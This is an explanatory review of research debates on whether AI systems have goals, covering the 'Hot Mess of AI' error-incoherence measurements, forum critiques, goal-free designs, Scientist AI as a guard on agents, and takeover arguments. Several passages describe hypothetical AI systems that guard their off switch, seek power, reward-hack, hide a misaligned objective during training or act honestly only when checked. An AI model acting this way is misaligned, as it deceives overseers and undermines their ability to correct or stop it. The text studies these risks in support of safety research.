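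The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein noted that the trends were still larger than the statistical error in the averages. Averaging helps correct imperfect judgments only if the raters had the same quality in mind. Otherwise, it produces a precise ranking that doesn't measure any single quality.

Two commenters discussed this problem in 2026 under RobertM's forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One argued that the first two questions make people think of something that has one specific goal, which is largely why a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. Simple things are easy to describe as maximisers because they do so little. Everything a thermostat does can be explained by a single target temperature, but Google sells advertising, builds phones and runs data centres. Google may do all of this skilfully,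 so its low ranking could mean only that it has many goals.

The third question is about parts that work against each other. The commenter's example is a person who keeps making the same resolution and abandoning it, without learning from the failures. Someone with one simple goal could undermine herself in this way more often than someone with many complicated goals.

Even if intelligent things do undermine themselves more, they may still achieve more. The other commenter thought Google was probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more powerful. Sohl-Dickstein had raised this possibility himself, suggesting that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A company of ten people that directs 90 per cent of its effort towards a common aim has the equivalent of nine people working on it,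 while a company of 10,000 that directs only 30 per cent has the equivalent of 3,000.

The same commenter imagined an early civilisation of orcas, which would be much safer living near nematode worms than near humans, even if the worms are more coherent. RobertM concluded that coherence in the raters' sense has nothing to do with how much harm one agent can do to another.

Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that raters may mistake actions they don't understand for incoherent ones. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but an observer will understand fewer of a crow's reasons. A survey of opinions can't rule this out, and he called for measures that don't depend on anyone's judgement.

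### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Sohl-Dickstein and the other authors of *The Hot Mess of AI* offered one such measure. They gave models the same task many times and compared the mistakes. If a weak chess player falls for the same trap in every game, her errors are mostly *bias*, a consistent departure from the right result. If she blunders differently each time, they are mostly *variance*, the scatter of her results around their own average. The two add up to the total error:

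error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9 and its error incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias. Its mean squared error is also 9, but all of it comes from variance, so its error incoherence is 1. Error incoherence differs from the coherence of preferences that money pumps test.

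A model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time. If bias² falls from 0.04 to 0.01 while variance stays at 0.01, the total error falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Error incoherence rises from 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 to 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, even though the model's answers vary no more than before.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge (GPQA and MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether a model would accept being switched off. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used probability-based versions of the formula.

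For software repairs, they recorded which automatic tests the repaired program passed. The formula has a curious consequence here. If a model passes a particular test in a share p of its runs, then for that test:

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error incoherence = p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p

A model that passes the test in 10 per cent of its runs has an error incoherence of 0.1, and one that passes in 90 per cent has 0.9. A model's error incoherence on a single test therefore rises as the model improves, until it passes every time and there is no error left to divide. The measure also can't show whether the runs failed in the same way, because it records only that they failed.

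### Longer reasoning and larger models

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and agents that repair software take a series of actions. Hägele and colleagues' most consistent result was that error incoherence rose with the length of these sequences. They grouped questions by how much reasoning the models used and found this pattern in every setting where they could measure incoherence. On open-ended safety questions, which had no single right answer to measure bias against, the answers varied more as the reasoning became longer.

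Sonnet 4's answers to one question about being disconnected switched between two options almost every time. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it isn't typical. A model's answer to such a question also may not predict what it would do. Still, someone trying to forecast how Sonnet 4 would react to an off switch would have learned very little from asking it once.

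Models also reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. One commenter under RobertM's post thought this made the result trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and nobody should expect a consistent wrong aim to grow as tasks get harder. That doesn't follow for every measure, since on a single pass-or-fail test, a model that fails more often has lower error incoherence.

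To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question by whether they used more or less reasoning than the median for that question. The answers with more reasoning were clearly more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The researchers found the same pattern in software repairs when they compared runs with more actions to runs with fewer.

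Another critic offered an explanation that this comparison doesn't rule out. For many questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers look plausible, while a longer argument can be found for any answer. The questions themselves would then cause answers to vary more as reasoning gets longer. If so, the trend could still help to predict how models fail, but it would be weak evidence that they pursue a goal less consistently the longer they reason.

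Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a different effect from the model reasoning for longer unprompted. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced error incoherence more. If bias² and variance are both 0.04, error incoherence is 0.5, and averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and error incoherence to 0.2. Averaging is mainly useful for questions that someone can ask again, though, because an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

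The results on model size were mixed, and reasoning length predicted incoherence better than size did. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest group, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Results for Google's Gemma 3 models were similar, though RobertM pointed out that Gemma 3's error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. For Meta's Llama 3 models, error incoherence on MMLU did not rise with size, even in the hardest group.

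An artificial task showed a clearer trend. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers took this to suggest that larger models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

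RobertM objected that the smaller networks had high bias because they couldn't follow the path, and nobody would say that they wanted to arrive somewhere else. The variance in this task also differs from the variance in the others. The networks always gave their most probable output, so a network that started twice from the same point would end in the same place. The distance by which it missed varied only with the starting point.

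Sohl-Dickstein replied to RobertM that error incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings compared in the paper's summary of this question, and that the third was mixed. The two are the artificial task and his 2023 survey, so the case for a rise depends heavily on the survey's idea of coherence. The data better support his more modest conclusion that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less incoherent. Even this may not apply to the much more capable models released since Hägele and colleagues did the work in the summer of 2025.

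### What varies when answers vary

RobertM mainly objected to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English it suggests confusion, but a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent while hardly ever going wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model. He still preferred a highly capable model with mostly random errors, because if it pursued a goal nobody had trained into it, it wouldn't pursue the same one every time.

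Another of the paper's authors accepted that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" for what they had measured. The abstract in the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

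A commenter who defended the paper argued that variance might still be evidence about goals. A very capable system with the wrong objective would usually be able to identify the action that best served that objective, and would take it every time. In one experiment, for example, an agent that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game instead learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Errors that differ from run to run are therefore some evidence that a system is not competently pursuing a wrong goal.

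These errors are much weaker evidence that a system has no goal at all. A chess player who falls for the same trap every time and one who blunders at random both want to win. The first player's bias can come from a gap in knowledge, and the second's variance from lapses of attention. If a model's answers scatter evenly around the right one, a natural explanation is that the model is aiming for it and often missing.

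Varied behaviour can also be the best way to pursue a goal. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will soon lose to an observant opponent, so a good player chooses at random. Another commenter worried that the measure would label such play incoherent. This is less of a problem for multiple-choice tests, where each question has one right answer and guessing at random gains nothing. It would be a serious problem for anyone applying the measure to negotiation or war.

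The measure compares separate runs, but a single run can do a lot of damage. Suppose an agent settles on a different wrong goal each time it starts and pursues it competently until it stops. Its results would vary greatly between runs, so its error incoherence would be high. The commenter who defended the paper thought such a system would be unstable, because unless it remembered its goal it might pick another the next day. However, a language-model agent can usually reread what it wrote earlier in the same task, and that could be enough memory. The author who suggested the new name said the paper hadn't studied consistency within a single run, among other things.

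RobertM complained that the paper more or less assumes away systems that hide their goals, which might look friendly and incoherent for as long as anyone was measuring them. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive system fits the framework easily, because consistently bringing about an outcome that people don't want is bias. He is right about the definition, but researchers would find the bias only if they tested the system in situations where it acted on its hidden goal and knew what outcome to compare it with. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets and believed that none of them significantly rewarded the wrong thing. They expected bias to dominate where developers had trained a model towards a badly chosen objective, and this affects which research they think matters most.

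They also gave a general reason to expect inconsistency. A language model produces a long series of internal states, and only a vanishingly small proportion of systems that do this act as optimisers of one fixed objective. RobertM answered, using a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet language models do this very well because training is a directed search, not a random choice of systems. Sohl-Dickstein said this was his point, since developers have to work hard for nearly every useful property. He and RobertM seem to agree on the mathematics and to differ over how much of developers' present work makes models consistent optimisers.

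Finding out why a model failed would tell us more about its goals than the variance does. The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests a way to do this for harmful actions, though its author hadn't tried it. The first step is to repeat important information from earlier in the task just before the model makes its decision. If the model then acts well, it had probably lost track of the information. The second step is to give the model an explicit chance to ask for more information. This would help if it had failed to look, like the models that measured each block only once. The author expects these steps to prevent most failures and attributes the rest to the model's values. Repeating the information is much like telling the child that her queen is under attack, and a model that still takes the harmful action may not have been trying to avoid it.

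## How the intuitions lead to different research priorities

People who disagree about whether a system has a goal can also disagree about how to find out. In January 2021, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what researchers in AI safety, psychology and philosophy had written about goal-directedness. They adopted Vanessa Kosoy's suggestion that intuitions play the same role in philosophy as experimental data do in science. On this view, a definition should match people's intuitions in simple and obvious cases, and rejecting one intuition requires strong support from most of the others.

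### Five tests for a definition

The reviewers drew five tests from what they read:

- Restricted goals: not every utility function can count as a goal, or else the twitching robot has one.
- Explanation: the more goal-directed a system is, the more a goal should improve on a mechanical account in predicting what it does.
- Generalisation: a more goal-directed system should adapt better when its surroundings change.
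- Far-sightedness: a more goal-directed system should have goals that reach further into the future.
- Efficiency: a system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but the more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it should pursue it.

Shimi later stressed that he and his co-authors had found these properties in the literature and were not claiming that every goal-directed system must have them. The tests were supposed to make anyone who proposed a definition discuss them. The reviewers tried them on several existing proposals, with roughly these results:

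| Test | Dennett's intentional stance | Ngo's six criteria | Kosoy's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Doesn't say what a goal is | Goals consist of the system's own concepts, which are hard to identify | A goal is a utility function with a set of beliefs |
| Explanation | Strong | Satisfactory | Clear only for a perfect score |
| Generalisation | Good | Good | Good |
| Far-sightedness | Not discussed | Required | Not mentioned |
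| Efficiency | Increases | Should increase | Increases |

They thought the two most promising proposals were Kosoy's measure and the formal version of Dennett's idea, which compares a utility function with a mechanical explanation. They left self-awareness out of their tests because only Ngo had asked for it.

The five tests combine the intuitions of people who wanted the concept for different purposes. Far-sightedness, for example, comes almost entirely from AI safety. A definition could therefore pass all five tests and match nobody's idea of a goal. The reviewers themselves noted that quantilisers cast doubt on the efficiency test, since a quantiliser may achieve its goal while holding back.

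This method calls for building small examples and checking definitions against them. In *Goal-directedness*, a researcher describes the start of one such project, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund and supervised by Shimi. The researcher planned to calculate the proposed measures in toy environments, then change a detail and see whether the results changed too much. For example, an agent might collect some of several identical-looking objects, apparently at random. If an explanation can include a hidden property that only the collected objects have, a goal explains the behaviour very simply. The researcher expected any definition to break down for very simple systems, because saying that a ball wants to reach the ground takes about as many words as saying that it falls. The twitching robot would therefore not be a serious problem for a definition that allows degrees of goal-directedness.

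Shimi hoped that a clearer concept of goal-directedness would give people overseeing an AI system something to check during training. In one family of methods, an AI answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and giving each to another AI. One of those AIs could slant its answer to influence the final decision. Such manipulation probably requires planning beyond the smaller question, so a measure of goal-directedness might help detect it.

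### What the definition is for

After reading a draft of the review, Shah thought its discussion of explanation gave a reasonable account of what people mean by goals. But he wants a definition in order to understand the risk from AI, and he doubted that this one could tell us much about it. A commenter, probably Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed looking for a definition on which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense, and concluding that the arguments are wrong if there isn't one. Shah later took a similar position. He accepted that the five tests might help find definitions, but said he would choose the one that made the risk argument work best.

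Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to show directly that no definition makes the arguments work. He preferred to formalise the ideas people already seem to have in mind, then see whether the arguments hold. If the arguments failed, he would count this as strong evidence against them in general, though he expected them to hold. The commenter answered that trying hard to find a definition that makes the arguments work, and failing, would be better evidence, or at least a different kind.

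The Misspecified Goal argument depends on two claims about goals. The first is that advanced systems will have them, and the second is that a slightly wrong goal would turn a capable system against people. Because both claims use the same concept, choosing a convenient definition can only help the argument so much. If a system has a goal only when it would resist being switched off, the second claim becomes much easier to support, but the first becomes much harder. If thermostats count as having goals, the reverse is true. A definition helps the argument only if both claims are plausible under it. Intuitions about examples such as the thermostat are still useful, because they can reveal that someone has used one meaning of "goal" to support the first claim and another to support the second.

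Shah's method starts with the predictions. A researcher would take one, such as that a robot will guard its off switch, and work out what properties the robot would need to do this: information about the switch, some means of protecting it, and a goal that it can serve better by staying on. The researcher would then try to find out which of these properties future systems are likely to have, whether or not anyone calls the combination "goal-directedness".

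Ngo wanted a definition that explains how goals arise. Some definitions let us predict what an existing system will do from its past behaviour, but Ngo thought it more important to predict how a system will behave before anyone has observed it, based on how it will be trained. He gave three reasons. First, nobody has an artificial general intelligence to study. Second, a deceptive system might behave well for as long as anyone is watching. Third, if engineers build a dangerous system, they will need to know which part of its training produced its goals before they can change that training.

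Shimi thought researchers should first define goal-directedness in a way they can check in a system, then study how training produces it. Ngo answered that the two tasks have to proceed together, with each new example leading to a better definition. He also thought the examples should be systems someone could build, so a small network that has learned noughts and crosses deserves more attention than a table with an entry for every situation in the world. Under Ngo's approach, researchers would look for traits that add a lot to a system's danger and little to its usefulness, then try to design training that prevents them. Shimi didn't think anyone understood the traits well enough yet to do this.

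### Designs without goals

In 2019 Shah concluded from the twitching robot, and from the agent that never uses its knowledge, that an intelligent system need not have goals. Since he also thought that giving a powerful system the right goal looked very hard, he recommended looking for other designs. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* lists three:

- a system that follows instructions with common sense, and so doesn't stop its user from giving it a new instruction
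- a corrigible system, which roughly means one that helps people to correct it and stay in control
- a collection of limited services in place of a single agent

One can describe these designs as pursuing goals. The instruction-follower, for instance, could have the goal of carrying out orders without doing anything that people would reliably judge to be crazy. Shah didn't want to build it that way, because a slightly wrong goal would probably have bad results. He hoped that common sense could be part of how the system reasons, so that there would be no utility function to get wrong. He said he didn't know how to build such a system, but that nobody knew enough to rule it out.

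A system can have a mistaken idea of common sense even if nobody has written that idea down as a utility function, but its mistakes might do less harm than a maximiser's. A maximiser searches for whatever scores highest, including actions that score highly only because of the mistake. A system that doesn't search this way would come across such actions less often. Whether that reduces the harm enough depends on how good the system is at finding unusual actions, and this ability is also much of what makes it useful.

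The idea of limited services comes from Eric Drexler, who calls it Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does one bounded task with limited time and resources, much like the route planner. Drexler expects superintelligence to arrive in this distributed form before anyone builds a single superintelligent agent. In Shah's illustration, developers train one service to spend an hour producing a good plan. Another takes the plan, spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for whichever service comes next. Each may pursue a goal during its hour, but neither tries to bring about anything after that.

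This suggests research on how to keep tasks small and connect them safely. The connections matter because a thousand one-hour steps amount to nearly six weeks of continuous work on one plan. If the instructions for step 400 include "make sure step 401 can run", the collection might protect itself even though no single service would. Ngo has noted that a group can be more of an agent than any of its members, and Rajcic and Søgaard suggest modelling goal-directedness as emerging from interactions among many agents. Testing Drexler's services one at a time would miss goal-directedness of this kind.

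Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and his colleagues have gone further and proposed an AI that doesn't act. Their "Scientist AI", from 2025, would have two parts. One would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include uncertainty estimates in their output. People could use the system for research or as a guard on AI agents. As a guard, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes serious harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high. The proposal was a research plan, and in June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

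Steven Byrnes had suggested related designs in a comment on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. One was a question-answering system that computes for a fixed number of steps and gives its best guess without modelling the effects of its answer. It couldn't set out to deceive people, because that requires predicting how they will react. Byrnes thought it was an open question how to build such a system. Another design was a model of the world that people could browse like an encyclopedia. A user could look up the causes of Alzheimer's disease, or find out what would happen if she started a political movement.

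A system that only answers questions can still become part of something that pursues goals. Another commenter on Shah's post gave programs that prove or disprove statements as the standard example of AI without goals. Shah agreed, but pointed out that if someone asks such a program which action would maximize some function, and then takes that action, the resulting behaviour is goal-directed. The same would be true of Scientist AI, so its safety would depend partly on who asks the questions and on whether anyone connects its answers to a system that acts on them.

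### The pressure from competition

Shah agreed that people still have strong reasons to build goal-directed systems, because they want help with their own goals. If a machine becomes much more capable than its user, she will usually get better results by leaving most decisions to it. This shows only that the person and the machine together need to be goal-directed. She might choose a task each morning and let the machine plan only for that day. But a competitor whose machine plans for the whole year may do better.

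Machines that search for the best way to reach a goal find solutions that people don't expect. The usual example is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Shah regarded this as a good argument, since goal-directed behaviour is one of the few known ways for an AI to exceed human performance.

There may be political reasons too. A commenter, apparently Wei Dai, suggested that people who want to cooperate could build an agent together and check that it represents a combination of their values. A group that did this might outperform groups that had to rely on promises. People might also prefer an AI with explicit values they can check to one controlled by a distant stranger.

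Shah still hoped that people who understood the risk of a catastrophe would choose something else. For a company, that could mean giving up profit, even after allowing for its own expected losses from a disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a goal-directed system earns a company 100 a year and a safer one earns 80. Each year, the goal-directed system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs the world 10,000, of which the company would bear 500.

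| | Goal-directed system | Safer system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to the company | 100 − 0.01 × 500 = 95 | 80 |
| Expected value to the world | 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = 0 | 80 |

The company can understand the risk fully and still choose the goal-directed system. If ten companies do the same, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If one company withdraws, the chance falls only to about 8.6 per cent. Warning the companies would be enough if most of the harm fell on whichever one caused it. Otherwise, reducing the risk would take regulation, liability or an agreement between the companies.

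Competition could also reward restraint. In a later forum discussion, one participant argued that an agent that will do anything to reach its goal has trouble finding others to cooperate with it, so agents gain by visibly following rules. Someone who wants to get rich probably loses very little by refusing to murder anyone. The other participant accepted this, but pointed out that an agent could just as easily learn to be honest only with those who can tell when it is lying, in which case competition would favour agents that show restraint only while others can check on them.

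### Human weaknesses and the theory of planners

Wei Dai was about equally pessimistic about systems with goals and systems without them. In a comment on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he argued that nearly all the alternatives to goal-directed systems keep a person involved in decisions, so they inherit that person's weaknesses. People often fail to cooperate, their values drift, it is hard to see what they are thinking, and others can manipulate them. A system with the right goal could act well even when the people around it didn't.

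Shah answered that the goal would have to come from people, and so would have the same problems. Wei Dai suggested other sources, such as what idealised people would want, or a reliable procedure for solving philosophical problems. Shah asked why ordinary people couldn't hand decisions over to the idealised ones. Wei Dai replied that something might corrupt the ordinary people before that became possible, unless an AI already had the goal of deferring to the idealised people as soon as it could work out what they wanted. Shah accepted that a goal-directed AI could solve the problem this way, and that it wasn't clear whether a system without goals could.

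They also agreed that learning to solve philosophical problems reliably would help both approaches about equally. Someone persuaded by Wei Dai could therefore work on human judgement and how to protect it without first deciding whether machines should have goals.

Wei Dai also thought goal-directed agents had the advantage of an existing theory, which might one day let researchers reason rigorously about whether a design is safe. He knew of no comparable theory for corrigible systems, wasn't sure one was possible, and found such systems confusing to think about. Shah strongly agreed that the lack of a theory was the biggest drawback of designs without goals, but he was more willing to accept an adequate solution that nobody had formalised, because he didn't think there was time for a formal one.

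Kosoy attaches more importance to theory and wants better mathematics for agents that do have goals. She distinguishes strong from weak goal-directedness. A weakly goal-directed agent may make long-term plans in the physical world without fixed preferences or beliefs that stay consistent over time. She expects safe systems to be weakly goal-directed because their users are. But she thinks the strong kind is simpler, and compares studying the weak kind first to studying molecules without understanding atoms.

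Her other reason for studying capable planners is defence. If somebody else builds a dangerous AI, protecting people from it may require very sophisticated long-term plans, perhaps including extreme changes to how the world works. Being able to produce such plans is, in her view, almost the definition of goal-directed behaviour. She therefore doubts that systems that learn to plan by imitating people would be good enough. Whether they would depends on how capable an AI must be before it can overpower everyone else, and she considers three cases:

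- An AI could do it without being able to imitate a person even briefly. This would be a problem even for Kosoy's own design, in which an agent learns what its user wants through dialogue.
- An AI would have to be able to imitate people briefly, but not for long. Her design might then be ready in time, and planners based on long imitation would come too late.
- An AI would have to be able to imitate people for long periods, faster than they think. The imitators could then do the remaining safety work, but a dangerous planner would probably still win if someone released it before the defences were ready.

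The examples of small systems don't help us tell which of these is true. Kosoy and Shah also disagree about how much a theory could deliver. Kosoy guesses that there is a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence, which someone could describe in about twenty pages using known algorithms for other problems. Shah doubts that there is one true algorithm for planning. If Kosoy is right, researchers could learn a lot about real planners from a theory of ideal ones, but if Shah is right, they may learn more from the particular systems that companies build.

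### Plans that are dangerous in anybody's hands

Yudkowsky also thinks that dealing with dangerous AI would take very powerful plans, but he is much less hopeful about getting them safely. In a discussion with Shah and Ngo in late 2021, he defended an argument that Shah summarised roughly like this:

1. Plans that can change the course of the world require a system to predict consequences, notice obstacles and find ways around them.
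2. Developers select systems for impressive results, so they will eventually get systems that reason in this way.
3. Selecting for results does little to determine what the plans aim at, and most aims would lead a system to protect itself and gain power.
4. We should therefore expect a catastrophe by default.

Ngo suggested systems that state plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this would hardly help. He argued that if a plan is powerful enough to save the world and people can't understand it, carrying it out themselves can kill them just as well, while plans too weak to be dangerous in this way are also too weak to save anyone. He said he would drop the word "agent" if it confused somebody. His argument is about what the plans contain, so it matters very little to it whether the route planner counts as an agent.

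In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. This is a political priority more than a research one, and it follows from thinking that none of the technical proposals would work in time. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments and long parables instead of evidence. They have an interest in the outcome, because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they write that their critics say this will destroy the world. Still, their complaint identifies a real limit of arguing from examples, since a parable can show how a powerful planner might behave if people built one, but not that present training methods will produce one.

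### What training produces

Hubinger and his colleagues approach that problem by looking at a system's internal workings. They worry that training could produce an optimiser, meaning a learned search with its own objective, so they study when this happens and how the learned objective relates to the one the designers intended.

The worst case is an optimiser that has a different objective and is competent enough to hide this during training. Researchers have proposed adding an overseer's estimate of the danger to the training signal, but deception is hard to detect. Shimi explains that it might be easier to check whether a model makes long-term plans, because a system that cares only about the present has little reason to deceive anyone for a later benefit. The intuition that goal-directed systems are far-sighted would then also provide a practical test.

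Whether researchers count an example as goal-directed can directly affect their work. A tool that reliably finds searches inside networks would miss a model that had learned a huge collection of rules, even if the rules together had the same effects as a search for the wrong objective. Everitt has suggested that much of the reasoning about learned optimisers might also apply to learned systems that are goal-directed without an explicit search. If he is right, engineers need to look for other forms of goal-directedness as well as searches.

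Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors vary more from run to run as their reasoning gets longer. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody chose. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They conclude that research on reward hacking and badly chosen training goals has become more important relative to work on aligning or restraining a perfect optimiser. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success.

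The example of a distracted operator might lead one to expect a different priority, such as backups, alarms and independent checks, which are the usual ways to prevent accidents. Reward hacking, by contrast, is typically a consistent error, because a system that gains reward by exploiting a flaw is likely to exploit it again. The reasoning seems to be that if models rarely become consistent by accident, most of their consistent errors will be ones that developers trained into them. That is plausible, but Hubinger and his colleagues think training may produce a consistent goal by accident. Experiments on models deliberately trained to hide an objective would do more to settle this than further measurements of how much ordinary errors vary.

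### Whether the verdicts drive the work

Researchers' verdicts on the examples do not seem to determine their priorities. In several cases, researchers in this debate have changed one without changing the other, or have shared the same verdicts but done different work. Shah's case is the best documented.

Shah wrote at the start of *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that the post would make no recommendations, and that he found some other arguments for working on AI risk more compelling. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he recalled hearing many good ideas that didn't fit the picture of AI as a maximiser, which eventually led him to give up that picture. Christiano's approval-directed agent was a big influence on him. Shah's interest in other designs therefore came at least partly before his argument that intelligent systems need not have goals.

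His later change of view had little to do with the examples either. When he wrote the posts, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence. The agents of the time mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before. Training them to do a long job also seemed to require many complete attempts at it, and a thousand five-year terms as a chief executive would add up to 5,000 years of experience. He later came to think the method had a better chance, so he expected powerful systems to be goal-directed, though he still didn't think it was clear that the method would make them so. He continued to defend his claims about coherence and the twitching robot.

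Shah changed his verdict on the approval-directed agent, but his reason for being interested in the design stayed the same because he still cared whether an agent's goals come from somebody else.

Even people who agree about the examples work on different things. Kosoy accepts Shah's central argument and wants a theory of strong planners. By 2021 Shah shared much of Yudkowsky's picture. He emphatically agreed that reasoning about consequences is a major source of danger, that plans with a large impact require it, and that people will build systems that do it. But he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought partial measures, such as having people carry out the plans, might prevent disaster until AI was capable enough to help make the world safe. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that systems would aim at something good enough even if people made little effort to ensure it,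 and he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

The argument from competition depends even less on the examples. A company that wants contracts will buy whatever wins them. If a lookup table could do that, the company would buy it, and its rivals would need something equally good. Whether the table has a goal would make no difference to the company or to anyone the table's moves harmed.

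The verdicts do seem to matter when they affect what researchers can imagine or what they try to measure. A clear example of an intelligent system without a goal can help someone who assumes that AI must maximise something, as Shah did when he entered the field. The verdicts also affect what researchers look for when they build tools for inspecting models. Those who count only explicit searches as goals will build different tools from those who count anything that reliably brings about an outcome.

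### What a shared definition would leave

If everyone used Ngo's six criteria, with fixed weights and a standard way of scoring systems, they could stop arguing about whether an approval-directed assistant counts as goal-directed. Kosoy and Shah would probably disagree less, since the long-term planner she calls weakly goal-directed may be close to something he was willing to consider.

Kosoy and Shah would still disagree about whether a capable general planner will seek resources and power. Kosoy expects instrumental subgoals to follow from general intelligence, while Shah thinks a system could find good plans for its user without pursuing such subgoals itself. A definition wouldn't settle this, but experiments might help. Researchers could ask an AI system to plan the defence of a simulated computer network, have people carry out the plans, and check whether it recommends steps that give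 it more computing power or make it harder to switch off, even when these don't help the defence. If it doesn't, Shah's view would gain some support, at least for systems of that ability.

Researchers would still have to find out which training methods produce high scores. A shared definition would help, because two laboratories could train similar systems in different ways and compare the results. It would also make it easier to test Hubinger's concern about learned objectives against Hägele and colleagues' expectation of inconsistent failure. The tests would be less conclusive for systems that could recognise when they were being tested and behave differently.

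Shah and Wei Dai's disagreement about competition depends on what companies and governments will do when a safer system costs more. The history of other dangerous technologies and the results of attempts at regulation are better evidence about that than any score. Their disagreement about formal theory would also continue, because researchers could agree on every example and still give very different estimates of how long a theory would take to develop and how soon people will build systems that need one.
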